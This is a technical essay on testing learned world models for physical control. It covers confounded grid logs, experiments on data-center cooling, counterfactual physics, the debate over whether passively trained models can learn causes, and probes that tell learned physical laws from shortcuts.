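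On a grid, known physics is the cheapest remedy. One fact is enough in the three-bus example: an extra megawatt of generation at bus 3 affects the lines exactly as a megawatt less of demand there would. The coefficients of *d* and G3 must therefore be equal and opposite, and of all the formulas that fit the logs, only the last one in the table meets this condition. With that single assumption, the logs determine the effect without any experiment. (Whether a model can acquire such knowledge without ever acting on the world is a separate dispute.)

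Comparing operators who behave differently can also reveal the effect. Suppose one shift follows the rule and another always generates 10 MW more. At a demand of 200 MW, the first shift sets G3 to 50 MW and the line carries 86.7 MW, while the second sets it to 60 MW and the line carries 80 MW. The extra 10 MW from G3 reduces the flow on the line by 6.7 MW, which is the true effect.

According to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), logs of this kind are generally sufficient if they include enough variety in the actions and no unrecorded factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. The second condition is easy to violate. Suppose the extra 10 MW appears only in hours when generator 2 produces 70 MW instead of 40 MW, and the log omits generator 2. At a demand of 200 MW, the line carries 70 MW in those hours, and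 the apparent effect is −1.67 MW per megawatt, two and a half times the true effect.

An experiment removes this risk. In each period, the tester tosses a coin to decide whether to add 5 MW to the rule's value of G3 or subtract 5 MW from it. Demand, generator 2 and everything else that affects the line will then be the same on average in both groups of periods, whether or not anyone records them. The average flows in the two groups will differ by 6.7 MW.

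The number of trials needed depends on what the tester can measure. If demand varies with a standard deviation of 30 MW and nobody records it, the flow varies by about 10 MW for that reason alone, and the tester needs about 400 independent trials to estimate the difference with a standard error of 1 MW. If the tester can run all the trials at the same demand and the meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 MW, four trials give the same precision.

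### Confounding by an existing controller at a data center

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem at a large Google data center. Dozens of units, each with a fan and a water valve, blow cooled air onto the server floor. The existing controllers kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. A model trained on these controllers' logs may learn this fixed difference and miss how the valve affects the air temperature. If temperatures hardly change in the logs, the model may also learn to predict no change.

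The researchers fitted the same kind of linear model to three sets of data and let a controller use each version for about a day. One set came from three hours of random exploration, in which each fan speed and valve position changed in small, capped steps within a range that past operation suggested was safe. The table compares the results. Costs combine fan power and water use in the study's own units and cover only readings near the temperature and air pressure targets.

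| Training data | Readings near target | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 85.8% | 110.2 |
| 1 week of logs from the existing controllers | 77.2% | 117.9 |
| 3 hours of actions that the current model rated best | 87.9% | 140.4 |

The week of logs contained 56 times as much data as either of the other sets, yet it produced a controller that cost more and stayed on target less often. The three hours of data in the last row covered a wider range of actions than the week of logs, but each action was the one that the then-current model preferred. A wide range of actions is therefore not enough if the plant's state determines them all.

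The three controllers ran on different days, so conditions differed. When readings far from the targets were included, the first two costs were almost equal, at 115.9 and 116.6. Lazic and colleagues therefore also compared the controllers under similar conditions, and the one trained on exploration data had a lower cost in all four combinations of water temperature and server load. The test covered only one plant and about a day per model, but the result is what one would expect from the theory.

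### Held-out interventions

Testing a model for this fault requires outcomes of actions that the training data do not contain. Yu and colleagues recommend matched branches, in which the tester starts twice from the same history, applies a different action each time, and compares the predicted difference with the real one. A simulator makes this easy because the tester can reset it to the same state, though the result is only as good as the simulator. On a real plant, the tester has to repeat small actions under conditions as similar as possible.

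The tester should first write down the action, the time over which its effects count, and how the rest of the plant will respond. On the three-bus network, raising G3's output by 1 MW reduces the flow on line 1–3 by 0.667 MW because generator 1 lowers its output to compensate. If generator 2 compensated instead, the reduction would be only 0.333 MW. Either prediction could be right, depending on which generator compensates.

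A tester can quickly check whether a model responds to actions, without collecting new outcomes, by keeping the state fixed, changing the action and seeing whether the prediction changes. *AnyGoal* (2026) applied this check to world models trained on recordings of an expert performing simulated robot tasks. When the expert's actions were more strongly directed toward the goal, the models' predictions changed less with the action, which suggests that the models relied partly on what the expert usually did. *AnyGoal* cautions that low sensitivity does not necessarily mean wrong predictions, since some actions have little effect.

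A model that ignores the action cannot be accurate when different actions have different effects. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that such a model has a minimum error that training cannot remove. For example, at a demand of 200 MW, the line carries 86.7 MW if G3 is at 50 MW and 80 MW if G3 is at 60 MW. A model that predicts the same flow for both must be wrong by at least 3.3 MW in one of the two cases. Yet *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) finds that most benchmarks measure output quality without testing whether predictions change appropriately with the action.

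Sensitivity alone is not enough, because the model fitted to G3 responds strongly to every change in G3 but in the wrong direction. In *Reduced-Order Models*, Ghosh (2026) requires predictions to have the correct sign, size and course over time. The course over time matters because a line can overload briefly while generators adjust, even if its final flow is within the limit.

A test report should give the share of actions for which the model predicts the correct sign of the effect, leaving out effects too small for the meters to detect. It should also give the typical and worst errors in the predicted size of the effect, separately for each type of action, since an overall average could hide a sign error for one generator.

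The accuracy a model needs depends on the system it will control. For robots handling objects on a table, Yu and colleagues suggest that a model should order the effects of actions correctly at least 70% of the time. They call their thresholds illustrative and want each field to set its own before testing. For a grid, 70% would be far too lenient, because a controller could worsen an overload in a large share of the cases where it tried to relieve one.

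The choice of held-out actions matters as much as the threshold. Yu and colleagues recommend testing with controllers that differ from those in the training data and with controllers optimized inside the model. Random hours from the same operators would not be enough. Developers can also train on matched branches, as *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) does by penalizing errors in the predicted difference between branches. If they do, the tester needs branches that the developers have not used.

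No set of trials will cover every action a controller might propose, so Ghosh's acceptance test requires the model, for every action it proposes, to either predict the consequence within a certified tolerance or declare that it cannot. A tester can check this by including actions well outside the training range and counting the confident wrong answers.

### Changing the physics

Changes to equipment can alter the effect of an action. If a utility doubled the reactance of line 1–3, power from generator 1 would split equally between the direct line and the path through bus 2. Raising G3 by 10 MW would then reduce the flow on line 1–3 by 5 MW instead of 6.7 MW. A model that had only memorized the old ratio would correctly predict a reduction but overestimate its size.

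Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, tested changes of this kind in three simulated systems: charged particles on a ring, particles in an electromagnetic field on a grid, and shallow water. ("Counterfactual" here means a changed physical law, which is a question about intervention in Pearl's terms.) Their models have only about 9,000 adjustable parameters and a partly fixed structure. In particular, the researchers specified how a physical quantity θ, such as charge or gravity, enters the equations:

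rate of change = θ × *g*(state) + *h*(state)

The model learns *g* and *h* from data. If both are accurate for the states the system visits, the formula also gives the right answer for a new θ. The DC equation for a power line has a similar form, with 1/*x* multiplying the difference in angle.

The researchers compared this model with control models that each lacked some of the structure. One had a similar number of parameters but no built-in physics. Another kept much of the structure but learned the role of θ freely. The table gives the number of training runs in which the model responded correctly to a reversed charge, and the error after a change in gravity.

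| Change in physics | Full structure | No built-in physics | Role of θ learned freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge reversed, ring | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Charge reversed, grid | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Gravity raised from 1.0 to 1.5, water (normalized squared error) | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2,500 | 1.06 |

Every trajectory in the training data rotated in the same direction. The models without the specified formula learned this direction as if it were a law and kept predicting it after the charge changed sign. The controls isolate the formula, so they are strong evidence that the formula, rather than the number of parameters, was responsible for the success.

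The structured model failed in two of three cases when the researchers changed a quantity whose role they had not specified. Its error rose 111-fold for the width of the particles on the ring and about a billionfold for an exponent in the water's pressure law. For particle width on the grid, it rose sevenfold, below the tenfold increase that the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for failure. Models given the missing relationship succeeded in all three cases. The structured model still returned predictions in the failures that Wang and colleagues call "refusals", and those predictions were wrong, so it would fail Ghosh's test unless a separate check flagged the change.

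A useful rule from the study is that the new value must lie outside the range in the training data. A value inside that range tests only interpolation, which models without the right structure may also do well. However, the three systems are simulations, and people supplied the crucial formula. In a real plant, engineers may not know how to represent wear or a fault in the equations.

### Judging the actions that the model leads to

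A controller uses predictions to choose actions, so the last test compares the model's prediction for the chosen action with what happened. Yu and colleagues call the difference the exploitability gap. In the example with a demand of 246 MW, the model fitted to G3 predicted a flow of 100 MW and the real flow was 104 MW, a gap of 4 MW. They surveyed roughly forty studies that use world models to train or evaluate controllers or to generate training data, and found essentially none that reported this gap.

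*CausalNav* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) tested whether a model that predicts well also helps a controller act well. It used two standard tasks, CartPole, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and Pendulum, in which it swings a weight upright. On CartPole, the learned model found 70% of the true causal links between variables, and 53% of the links it predicted were real. Its normalized one-step prediction error was 0.56. The researchers say such a model would count as working by the usual standards.

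Over ten training runs, the accuracy of the causal links had no detectable relationship with the improvement in control (correlation −0.15). Runs with worse predictions tended to improve more (correlation 0.71 between prediction error and improvement). On Pendulum, a version that gave the model's output more weight scored 34 to 54 points worse than the controller without it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model was useless for choosing actions in one task and harmful in the other.

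Both results need qualification. On CartPole, a safeguard let the model's advice reinforce the action the controller already preferred but never change it, so the model could not help. The run with the largest prediction error scored 156 points above the comparison controller, but the safeguards had switched off the advice entirely in that run, so the advice cannot have caused the improvement. The harm on Pendulum appeared only in development runs. In the final runs, a rule that the researchers chose after seeing both tasks disabled the model on Pendulum before training, so they had no prediction error to report there.

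A more decisive experiment would run the same controller from the same starting states with and without the advice, and let the advice change the action.

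## Whether a model that has never acted on the world can know causes

In the three-bus example, one physical fact was enough to recover the true effect of local generation from misleading logs. An engineer would know that fact from study and from years of running equipment, while a language or video model would have learned it from data that people produced. Some researchers doubt that learning this way gives a model causal knowledge. If they are right, a tester should distrust such a model's predictions about new actions, however fluently it explains the physics.

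Their argument has four steps:

1. Causal knowledge is knowledge of what would follow from an intervention.
2. Observation alone does not determine what would follow, as the causal hierarchy theorem and the operators' rule showed.
3. Models trained on text and video only observe.
4. They therefore lack causal knowledge, or have only words for it that nothing ties to the world.

Researchers call the missing tie "grounding".

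### Who makes the argument

In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) draw on neuroscience to argue that animals learn what their actions do by acting, and that humans then attach language to what they have learned. Developers of robot models mostly work in the opposite order, starting with a language model and adding vision and action later. A person handles fragile things before learning the word "fragile", but a robot model built this way learns the word first.

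In one of their examples, a moving animal's brain sends a copy of the motor command to its sensory systems, which cancel the sensations that the movement should cause. What remains mostly comes from the outside world. A grid controller must similarly separate the effect of its own command from a change in demand. Someone who only watches a recording can't use this method because they have no command of their own to subtract.

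Some of the evidence from Pezzulo and colleagues weakens the argument. Brain cells that support navigation show organised activity before an animal has explored anything, and the animal's actions then calibrate them. Those actions therefore don't supply all the structure, which leaves open whether a developer could supply some of it by other means. Pezzulo and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether passive training will run into fundamental limits, and they think active and passive learning might arrive at similar representations of some domains, such as space.

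Others are more sceptical. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, says that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) summarises a 2022 workshop where the philosopher Lisa Miracchi gave a talk entitled "Why Intelligent Reasoning Must Be Embodied". *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) states that language models lack an embodied understanding of the physical world.

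### Other people's experiments

The argument depends on two meanings of "passive". Pezzulo and colleagues call training passive when someone other than the learner selects the data. The causal hierarchy theorem concerns data that are passive in a second sense, because they contain no interventions. A laboratory report is passive only in the first sense, since it records the results of interventions.

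A model that reads the results of the coin-toss experiment on the three-bus network can learn the effect of local generation as well as one that ran the experiment itself, because chance determined the action and the record includes that action.

Physics papers, equipment manuals and accident reports contain many descriptions of people acting on things. Video also shows such actions, and robots can learn from it. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist describes robots that learned to insert keys and spread peanut butter from recordings of people steering them through the tasks. He had expected both tasks to require force sensors, but the robots needed only cameras.

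Recordings of skilled people have the same weakness as the operators' logs, because the people chose their actions for reasons. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) finds that models trained on demonstrations can mistake the demonstrators' habits for how the system works. Variety in the demonstrators' behaviour helps, because it can partly substitute for an experiment.

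### Physics problems as a test of second-hand knowledge

A critic can reply that the model only repeats what experimenters wrote. Willig and colleagues say that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data" (quoted in Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*). If so, the models should do badly on problems whose answers nobody has published.

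*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 such problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could search the literature and write programs, but received no hints. According to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), it solved nearly 90% when its answers were first marked. The experts then found errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, the model's score was 49 out of 50, or 46 without web search.

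Reciting published answers cannot explain these scores. The problems mostly call for adapting known techniques, as Chandra and colleagues point out, and the models seem to have memorised much of the literature. But a tester usually wants a model to adapt what is known, by applying an established law correctly to a case that nobody has worked out.

The one problem that Astra missed was to find the equation behind a given curve. Diagnosing a fault from meter readings also means working backwards from effects to causes, so more problems of this kind would be useful. One failure is weak evidence, especially since the solution partly depended on wordplay.

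For the Yale-led study *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 250 questions from four older tests on which models appeared to do badly. The original graders had marked every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at these questions wrong. The physicists found a real physics error in only 12 cases. In 143 cases the question or the reference answer was faulty, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer.

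The 12 in 250 figure measures the quality of the marking, not the model's error rate. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the four tests, the model still got about 21% of its attempts wrong after the researchers removed the faulty questions.

Some of the remaining errors would matter in a control room, because they come from applying a correct result without checking whether its conditions hold. In one problem, a projectile explodes in flight, and the model applied a valid rule about the fragments' centre of mass to the places where they land. The rule describes the fragments at a single instant, but they can land at different times. Two weaker models in the study by Chandra and colleagues used formulas for five-dimensional spacetime in a four-dimensional problem. A model makes the same kind of mistake if it applies the two-to-one split of power after line 1–3 has opened.

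All these questions state the relevant facts and have one right answer. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) gave models 56 complete research projects, from reading the literature to writing the manuscript. None of the 26 configurations passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts. Reviewers mainly blamed reasoning that wasn't rigorous enough and limited expert intuition, rather than gaps in physics knowledge.

### Learning how to experiment by watching

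Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a learner that only watches others can learn to discover causes for itself. They trained a neural network to imitate recorded demonstrations by an expert program. Each demonstration involved a new system of five variables, A to E, with randomly chosen causal links. The expert set each variable in turn to see how the others changed, then used the results to make a specified variable as large as possible. In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly.

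The network then acted on systems in which D was the main influence on E, and came close to the best possible score. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value so far or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even when the combination was new to it.

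A language model with 70 billion weights, trained only to predict the next word, could also apply such strategies to new cases, but only when its prompt included a few worked examples with explanations.

The network learned a method passively, but it learned the facts about each new system from its own experiments. When it could only observe a new system, it could not find the causes reliably. Similarly, a model may have learned from textbooks that a randomized test, such as a coin toss, separates the effect of local generation from that of demand. To learn those effects at a particular plant, it still needs someone to run the test there or let the model run it.

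### Acting without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that understanding causes requires interaction, in which an agent acts, sees what changes and connects the two. They deny that the agent needs a body, since a digital environment with consistent rules can provide the same feedback. They allow that physical intuition may require a body but hold that intelligence does not require physical intuition.

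That concession matters more for infrastructure than for the general argument, because a controller has to predict physical behaviour. But a grid controller interacts with the plant only through readings and commands, and a human operator in a control room mostly does the same. A body would add little there, though it might add more in jobs that involve handling objects.

Developers now train models partly by letting them act, for example by running code or controlling a simulated machine, so the claim that models only observe is also out of date. Pezzulo and colleagues note that this interactive stage is usually much shorter than the passive one before it. The model also learns the causes that hold in the software or simulator, which may differ from those in a real plant.

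Some language models already act on physical equipment. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) describes a Yale experiment in which Anthropic's Claude controls the laser pulses that strike a rubidium atom and collects the results. In one night it can do what would take a person a week. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with astonishingly good results after five iterations.

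Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a more systematic test with a simulated humanoid and ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

Between practice and scoring, the models could keep only the notes and code they had written, so whatever they had learned about the robot from practice had to pass through text. A gain from practice would be hard to reconcile with the view that words cannot carry causal knowledge. The score combines what a model knew beforehand with what it learned from 50 practice episodes, so a tester would compare scores with and without practice to measure the gain.

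Results on real robots are improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 previous attempts. General-purpose language models now rank first and second on an index compiled by the robot-evaluation company Playground, ahead of systems built specifically for robots. But Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

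These results are strong evidence against Brooks's strict position, but weaker evidence against Pezzulo and colleagues, who never claimed that passive training must fail. In Anthropic's tests, language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. Fast physical skill may therefore still depend on a component trained for the particular machine. *Robot-Use Agents* lists two further limits: language models' doubtful reliability in safety-critical work and the delay between their commands.

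### What good performance proves about causal knowledge

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, approached the question from the other end. They asked what an agent must know if it keeps making good decisions after its environment changes. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The environment consists of finitely many variables, including every common cause, and each has finitely many possible values. The agent need not observe them all.
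- The agent makes a single decision that does not influence the environment.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent knows which change has occurred and makes the best decision after every possible "local" change. A local change resets or relabels the values of a variable without regard to the others. Random mixtures of such changes also count.

Under these conditions, the agent's decisions reveal the full causal model of everything that affects the outcome, meaning which variables influence which and with what probabilities. The exceptions are so finely tuned that they have zero probability. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

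The three-bus network can illustrate the proof. Suppose an agent with no meter readings decides whether to raise an alarm about an overload on line 1–3. The alarm does not affect the grid. The penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a missed overload, so the agent should raise the alarm whenever the probability of an overload exceeds 20%.

The tester now announces a random mixture of two interventions. Someone will fix local generation at 20 MW with probability *p*, and will otherwise fix demand at 60 MW, which is too low to overload the line. As the tester raises *p* from zero, the agent switches to raising the alarm at *p* = 0.25. The probability of an overload with local generation fixed at 20 MW must then be 0.2/0.25, or 80%. The tester has therefore learned the effect of an intervention from the agent's decisions alone.

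A critic who accepts that an agent would pass all such tests must therefore accept that its decisions contain causal knowledge. The critic could still deny that the agent "understands" anything. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theorem leaves open whether and how the agent represents the causal model internally.

The theorem does not show that passive training is enough. Richens and Everitt state that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not determine one, which is the second step of the argument again. Nor could a tester ever check every local change. The theorem also excludes controllers, because their decisions influence the environment. Richens and Everitt expected that others could lift this restriction. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up entitled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models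 even under mediation*, where "mediation" means that the decision acts through the environment. (Whether safe control requires causal knowledge at all belongs to the later dispute over rules.)

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. The agent must be able to pursue goals with up to *n* successive sub-goals. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. Its choices then determine an estimate of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

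√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent that handles 101 sub-goals with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when an action has an even chance of producing some state, and at most 0.0047 when the chance is one in a thousand. The second limit is almost five times the probability itself, so the agent could treat such an event as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions. On a grid, rare events include the equipment failures that N-1 security guards against. A good record on ordinary goals, even long ones, therefore does not prove that a controller knows what happens after a fault.

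Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned a world model. They point out that adapting to a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Their theorem assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent observes all of it, and that its probabilities never change, whereas real equipment wears out and has unmeasured parts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the environment's state.

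### General laws and one particular plant

The physics results are good evidence that a model without a body can know general laws. Knowing how a particular plant behaves is different, but even then a model can sometimes learn what it needs without acting on the plant.

Suppose a utility has doubled the reactance of line 1–3 but forgotten to update its files. Bus 1 produces 100 MW and bus 2 produces 40 MW. The line would carry 80 MW with the old reactance, but the meter shows 60 MW. A model that applies the law of power flow and takes the other figures as correct can calculate the new reactance from this one reading. It can then predict the effect of an action that nobody has tried since the change.

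Other facts leave no trace in normal operation. In the earlier case, demand reaches 246 MW, and the controller should raise local generation from 73 to 76 MW to bring the flow on line 1–3 down to its limit of 100 MW. Suppose a worn valve limits the generator to 74 MW, but the generator has never run above 73 MW, so its logs are the same as a healthy generator's. When the controller orders 76 MW, it gets only 74 MW, and the line remains overloaded at 101.3 MW.

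The model could not have inferred the valve from the laws of electricity. An engineer with thirty years' experience at other plants could not have deduced it from the logs either, so the failure has little to do with whether the model has ever acted on the world. The missing evidence was a test of this generator above 73 MW. The model would not have had to run the test itself, since a recent entry in the maintenance log would have been enough.

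*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves a general version of this point for agents that plan with a learned world model. When such an agent does worse than it could, the fault may lie in the world model or in how the agent uses it. However long we watch the agent work, we cannot always tell which, even if the world model has been exactly right about everything that happened, because the answer can depend entirely on actions the agent never tried.

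Such gaps are hard to close in plants because many sensor readings rise and fall together and operators permit few experiments. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* calls learning causes under these conditions "practically intractable", at least from raw sensor data.

The argument therefore still casts doubt on predictions about how a particular plant responds to actions and faults that nobody has tested there. For each type of command, a tester should ask what range has been tried on that plant, when, and what has changed since. Outside that range, the model's prediction is a hypothesis, even if the model has learned all the relevant physics.

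## Telling a learned physical law from a shortcut

A model has some basis for predicting what happens outside the range where it has been tested if it has learned a physical law, but not if it has learned a shortcut, which is a rule that works only under the conditions of the training data. The fixed ratio between two line flows on the three-bus network was a shortcut, because it fitted every past state but failed once a line opened. Proposed tests for telling a law from a shortcut differ mainly in whether the tester must be able to retrain the model, read its internal values, or only give it inputs and compare its outputs with a known law.

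### The inductive bias probe

A small dataset is compatible with many rules, so every learning method favours some of them over others when it extends the data to new cases. This preference is its inductive bias. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use it to test foundation models, which developers train on a broad task so that others can adapt them to new ones. If such a model has learned what makes up the state of a physical system, a few examples of some new function of that state should be enough for it to generalise sensibly. The test has five steps:

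1. The tester writes down the state, meaning the quantities that determine what happens next according to the known law.
2. The tester makes up many small datasets. In each one, the output is a different, arbitrary function of the state.
3. The tester fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on each dataset, which means continuing its training on the new data.
4. Every copy predicts the outputs for the same set of new inputs.
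5. The tester compares the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

The tester checks whether the model's predictions depend only on the state, rather than marking each one right or wrong, because several functions of the state may fit the same small dataset.

Take a model trained on logs of switching commands for the three-bus network, where operators never open more than one line at a time. The state is the network's layout, and there are four: intact, or with one of the three lines out. The commands "open 1–3, close 1–3" and "open 2–3, close 2–3" both leave the network intact. For each small dataset, the tester tosses a coin for each layout and labels it 0 or 1. Two scores summarise the results:

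- respecting state = the probability of the same prediction for two inputs in the same state
- distinguishing state = 1 − the probability of the same prediction for two inputs in different states.

A model whose predictions depend only on the last command will often give different predictions for the two command sequences above, so it scores badly on respecting state. A model whose predictions depend only on whether any line is out scores perfectly on respecting state but treats the three outages alike. Three of the six possible pairs of different layouts combine the intact network with an outage, and this model's predictions for them differ in half of the datasets. Its predictions for the other three pairs, which combine two outages, never differ. If all six pairs are equally common, it scores 0.25 on distinguishing state. A model that tracked the layout perfectly would score 0.5, because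 two coin tosses agree half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect.

They tried this on transcripts of the board game Othello, where the state is the position on the board. On the original task, every trained model's top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time. But the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, scored 0.70 for respecting state, about the same as an untrained network of the same design (0.71). For distinguishing state it scored 0.62, worse than the untrained network's 0.84. The trained models tended to group different boards that allow the same next moves. Similarly, a model trained to predict the next entry in a grid's log might treat two states as the same because they usually lead to the same entry, even though they respond differently to a fault.

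Models with better scores also did better when the researchers adapted them to new tasks that depend on the board, such as predicting which player has more pieces.

### The orbit experiment

The best-known use of the probe concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues simulated solar systems with up to ten planets and listed the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable weights on 10 million of these sequences, or 20 billion tokens, the units into which a transformer's data are divided. On solar systems it had not seen, R² was above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

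Masses, positions and speeds vary continuously, so two inputs almost never share the same state. The researchers therefore checked whether inputs with similar states received similar predictions, and compared the results with those of a simple model that had direct access to the state. After fine-tuning on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

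They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force between a planet and its sun. To see which law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. The table shows the results for five samples of solar systems. In the formulas, *m*₁ is the planet's mass, *m*₂ is the sun's mass and *r* is the distance between them.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
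|---|---|
| True law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. When the researchers repeated the exercise with a model with direct access to the state, they recovered the correct law from every sample. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so each one probably means little by itself. The variation between samples is stronger evidence that the model did not learn a single law.

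A light planet's path does not depend on its own mass, so nobody can work out the size of the force on it from positions alone. This could have made the task impossible, so the researchers partly allowed for it by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. That model also did badly on the probe, and the formula for its predictions was *m*₁/exp(*r*), which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong.

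### Fitting ellipses or calculating forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how the experiment presented its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the transformer each bin as a separate token instead of a number. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so before training, the lists for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that even after training, these lists gave a poor map of space, with an R² of about 0.86 between the recovered coordinates and the true ones. In this map, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points. Without a good map, a model cannot work out distances reliably, and the force of gravity depends on distance.

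Using far fewer bins improved the map, and using plain numbers removed the need to learn one. But with plain numbers, small errors built up when the model used its predictions as inputs for the next ones, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. With the best noise level, the model predicted more accurately than the best version with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

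This model still did not calculate forces precisely until the researchers also shortened its context, the number of past positions it takes as input. With short time steps, Newton's law determines a planet's next position from its current position and the one before. The table shows how well the researchers could recover two kinds of quantity from the model's internal values.

| Positions in context | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
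|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve when it had a long context, much as Kepler described orbits, but it represented the gravitational force when the context was short, as Newton did.

These results show that a general-purpose transformer can learn forces from trajectories alone. They also appear to strengthen the warning that a model can predict accurately without having learned the law, because the ellipse-fitting model predicted orbits more accurately than the force-based one. A tester who compared only prediction errors would have chosen the ellipse-fitting model.

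That choice would matter if a passing star pushed the planet off its orbit. Soon afterwards, nearly all of its last 100 positions would still lie on the old ellipse, but the two latest positions and the law of gravity would be enough to calculate the new path. Liu and colleagues also expect force-based models to do better in unfamiliar conditions, but they present this as speculation.

The reply also leaves part of the original challenge unanswered. Every sun in its main dataset has the same mass, so the force depends only on where the planet is, and the model did not have to learn the role of mass. The researchers looked for forces in the model's internal values but did not fine-tune it on new tasks, so it is unknown whether it would pass the inductive bias probe. They also knew in advance that two positions would be enough. Engineers may not know how many past readings are enough for a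 real plant. For example, the two latest temperature readings in a cooling system may not be enough to determine how much heat the walls have stored.

### Reading the model without retraining it

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a tester who fine-tunes before measuring may measure the effects of the fine-tuning. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, propose a method called PhyIP that leaves the weights frozen. The tester runs the model, records its internal values *h* and fits a simple formula to them:

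estimated quantity = *W* × *h* + *b*

The numbers in *W* and *b* stay the same at every time step. This simple formula, a linear probe, can compute little physics by itself, so a good estimate suggests that the model had already done most of the computation. The tester then tries the probe on conditions outside the training range, such as a heavier sun, and uses symbolic regression to find the law that the probe's estimates follow.

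The researchers repeated the orbit experiment and tested models of three astrophysical flows, including a supernova. The table compares the frozen probe with full fine-tuning on conditions outside the training range.

| Method | Force in orbits: correlation with truth | Force in orbits: average error | Energy in supernova: correlation with truth | Energy in supernova: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
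| Linear probe, frozen model | 0.91 | 24.5% | about 0.2 | 140% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 81.5% | 0.71 | 18% |

A tester who relied on fine-tuning would have drawn the wrong conclusion in both the orbit experiment and the supernova test. In the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made it seem that the model had not learned something it had partly learned. In the supernova test, the models predicted the explosion poorly and the frozen probe found almost no trace of the energy, but fine-tuning taught a model enough about the energy to look competent.

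In a further control, a linear probe applied directly to the raw positions reached a correlation of only 0.45. This supports the orbit result, because much of the information must have come from the model's own calculations.

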